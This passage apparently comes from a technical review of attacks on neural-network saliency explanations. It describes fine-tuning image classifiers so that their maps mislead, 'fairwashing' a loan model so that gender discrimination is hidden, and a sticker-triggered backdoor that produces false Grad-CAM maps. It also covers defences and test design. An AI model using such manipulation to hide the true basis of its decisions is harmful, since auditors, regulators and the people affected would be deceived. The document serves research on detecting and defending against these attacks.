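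"Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation" describes further training of three ImageNet networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, with an added loss term that rewarded misleading maps. One version moved the relevance to the border of every image. For Grad-CAM, a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, this succeeded by the paper's criterion on 89%, 97% and 82% of 10,000 validation images, respectively. Another version tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire engine" in images that contained both. It worked well on VGG19 but almost never on DenseNet121. Across all the manipulations, top-1 accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, so the accuracy figures would not reveal the manipulation.

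A bound on image changes cannot cover this attack because such a bound compares two images in the same network. The attack manipulates the network and keeps the image the same, so ℓ is zero and the bound guarantees only that the manipulated network's map equals itself. It does not limit the difference between that map and the honest network's map.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) explains why a supplier has so much freedom to alter a network's saliency maps. Real photographs occupy only a thin surface, the data manifold, in the space of possible images. Training fixes the network's output on that surface but hardly constrains how the output changes in the far more numerous directions leading away from it. Suppose the surface has d dimensions and an image has D pixel values. Then for any target map, there is a second network with exactly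 the same outputs on the data and a gradient map whose mean squared error from the target is at most d/D, once the entries are suitably scaled.

Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 · income − taxes is then zero for every applicant, so the bank can add it to the score 1,000 times over without changing any decision. The weights for gender, income and taxes become

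(0.9, 400.1, −1000),

and gender now looks irrelevant.

This score is linear, apart from a final sigmoid that the gradient map leaves out, so it has no curvature and no ReLU to replace. The map is the same for every input, so it passes any stability test, yet it still does not show the discrimination. Averaging over noisy inputs would not reveal it either, because the maps being averaged are identical.

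An ordinary faithfulness test would also wrongly suggest that taxes matter enormously. Setting taxes to zero for an applicant whose income is 1 changes the score by 400, but every applicant with an income pays tax. A realistic change, which lowers income by 0.1 and taxes by 0.04, moves the score by only 0.01, while changing the applicant's gender from 1 to −1 moves it by 1.8.

Anders and colleagues propose projecting the map onto the data surface, which removes the part that points away from the data. In the loan example, this gives the unmanipulated and manipulated models the same map, about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and gender stands out again. For images, the data surface must first be estimated, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10. Without this projection, they had trained image networks whose maps showed the number 42. The maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the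 target, and the networks' accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

There is little evidence on smoothed maps. The main experiments of Anders and colleagues cover the gradient map, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP, none of them smoothed. Heo and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on a VGG19 trained to move relevance to the frame of the image. The model lost around 10% of top-5 accuracy before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong, and they concluded that averaged maps are much harder to fool. However, the loss targeted the ordinary gradient map. A supplier who knew that users would see SmoothGrad maps could put those into the loss, and might lose less accuracy for the same effect. Neither paper's main experiments include post-hoc softplus replacement, where a supplier could likewise put the softplus copy's map into the loss.

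Pixel flipping exposed one of the manipulated ImageNet networks. Heo and colleagues erased pixels from 10,000 images in the order given by the original network's map, and the manipulated DenseNet121 responded almost exactly as the original did. When they followed the manipulated map instead, the effect was weaker than when they erased pixels at random. The manipulation had changed the map but not which parts of the image the network used. The loan example shows why this check is unreliable when the supplier controls how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

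Some attacks change both the weights and the image. Baniecki and Biecek's survey describes a network that gives normal Grad-CAM maps for clean images but a false map when the image contains a particular sticker. Tests on clean images would not find this backdoor. According to the survey, no published defence clearly addressed such attacks. The survey also lists a method by Wicker and colleagues that certifies maps against changes to both the weights and the input, which is closer to what a regulator would need than any guarantee that covers only image changes.

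### What a convincing test needs

In 2023 Baniecki and Biecek called attacks that deliberately circumvent a defence of explanations "currently unexplored". This was a slight overstatement, given the audit and the earlier direct attacks on smoothed maps, but such tests were rare. They also noted that software libraries for secure machine learning lacked attacks on explanations, so each group had to build its own.

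A fair test starts with a gradient-based attack that optimises the map the user will see and keeps the original network's prediction fixed. The attack should run until further steps bring no improvement, and it should try several goals, including displacing the top-ranked pixels. The method of Pesce and colleagues, which blends in parts of another photograph and uses no derivatives, would be easy to add. If it changed a smoothed map more than the gradient-based attack did, with an equally visible change to the image, the gradient-based attack was probably too weak.

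Non-additive changes such as warps need a limit other than pixel distance, which would rule out a one-pixel shift that nobody would notice. The tester can instead cap how far pixels move and check with human viewers that the result still looks like the original. Random warps of the same size are a useful baseline. If they disturb the aligned map as much as the optimised warp does, the problem is ordinary instability, which affects users even without an adversary.

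The accuracy of the network that produces the saliency maps should be reported in the same table as the maps' robustness. With smooth training, that network is the predictor itself. With post-hoc replacement, it is a smoothed copy, and the table should also show how often the copy agrees with the original, because a copy whose accuracy has fallen to chance can still have very stable maps.

Testers have to measure faithfulness separately from robustness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats them as different properties. Testers should measure both at the same β, on the same images and against the original network.

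Measuring faithfulness on the manipulated images too helps separate two cases that a robustness score alone cannot distinguish. A warp or an added pattern may change which pixels the network relies on without changing its output. The map should then change as well, and the fault is in the network. If the network still relies on the same parts of the object but the map highlights other areas, the attack has produced a false explanation.

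Averages can also hide how few maps are both robust and faithful. If 60 of 100 maps are robust to the attack and 60 are faithful, anywhere from 20 to 60 maps could be both. Subhash and colleagues add a property they call homogeneity, which is how consistent a quality such as faithfulness is across different groups of inputs. A hospital, for example, would want to know whether the maps that fail come mostly from one type of scan or one group of patients.
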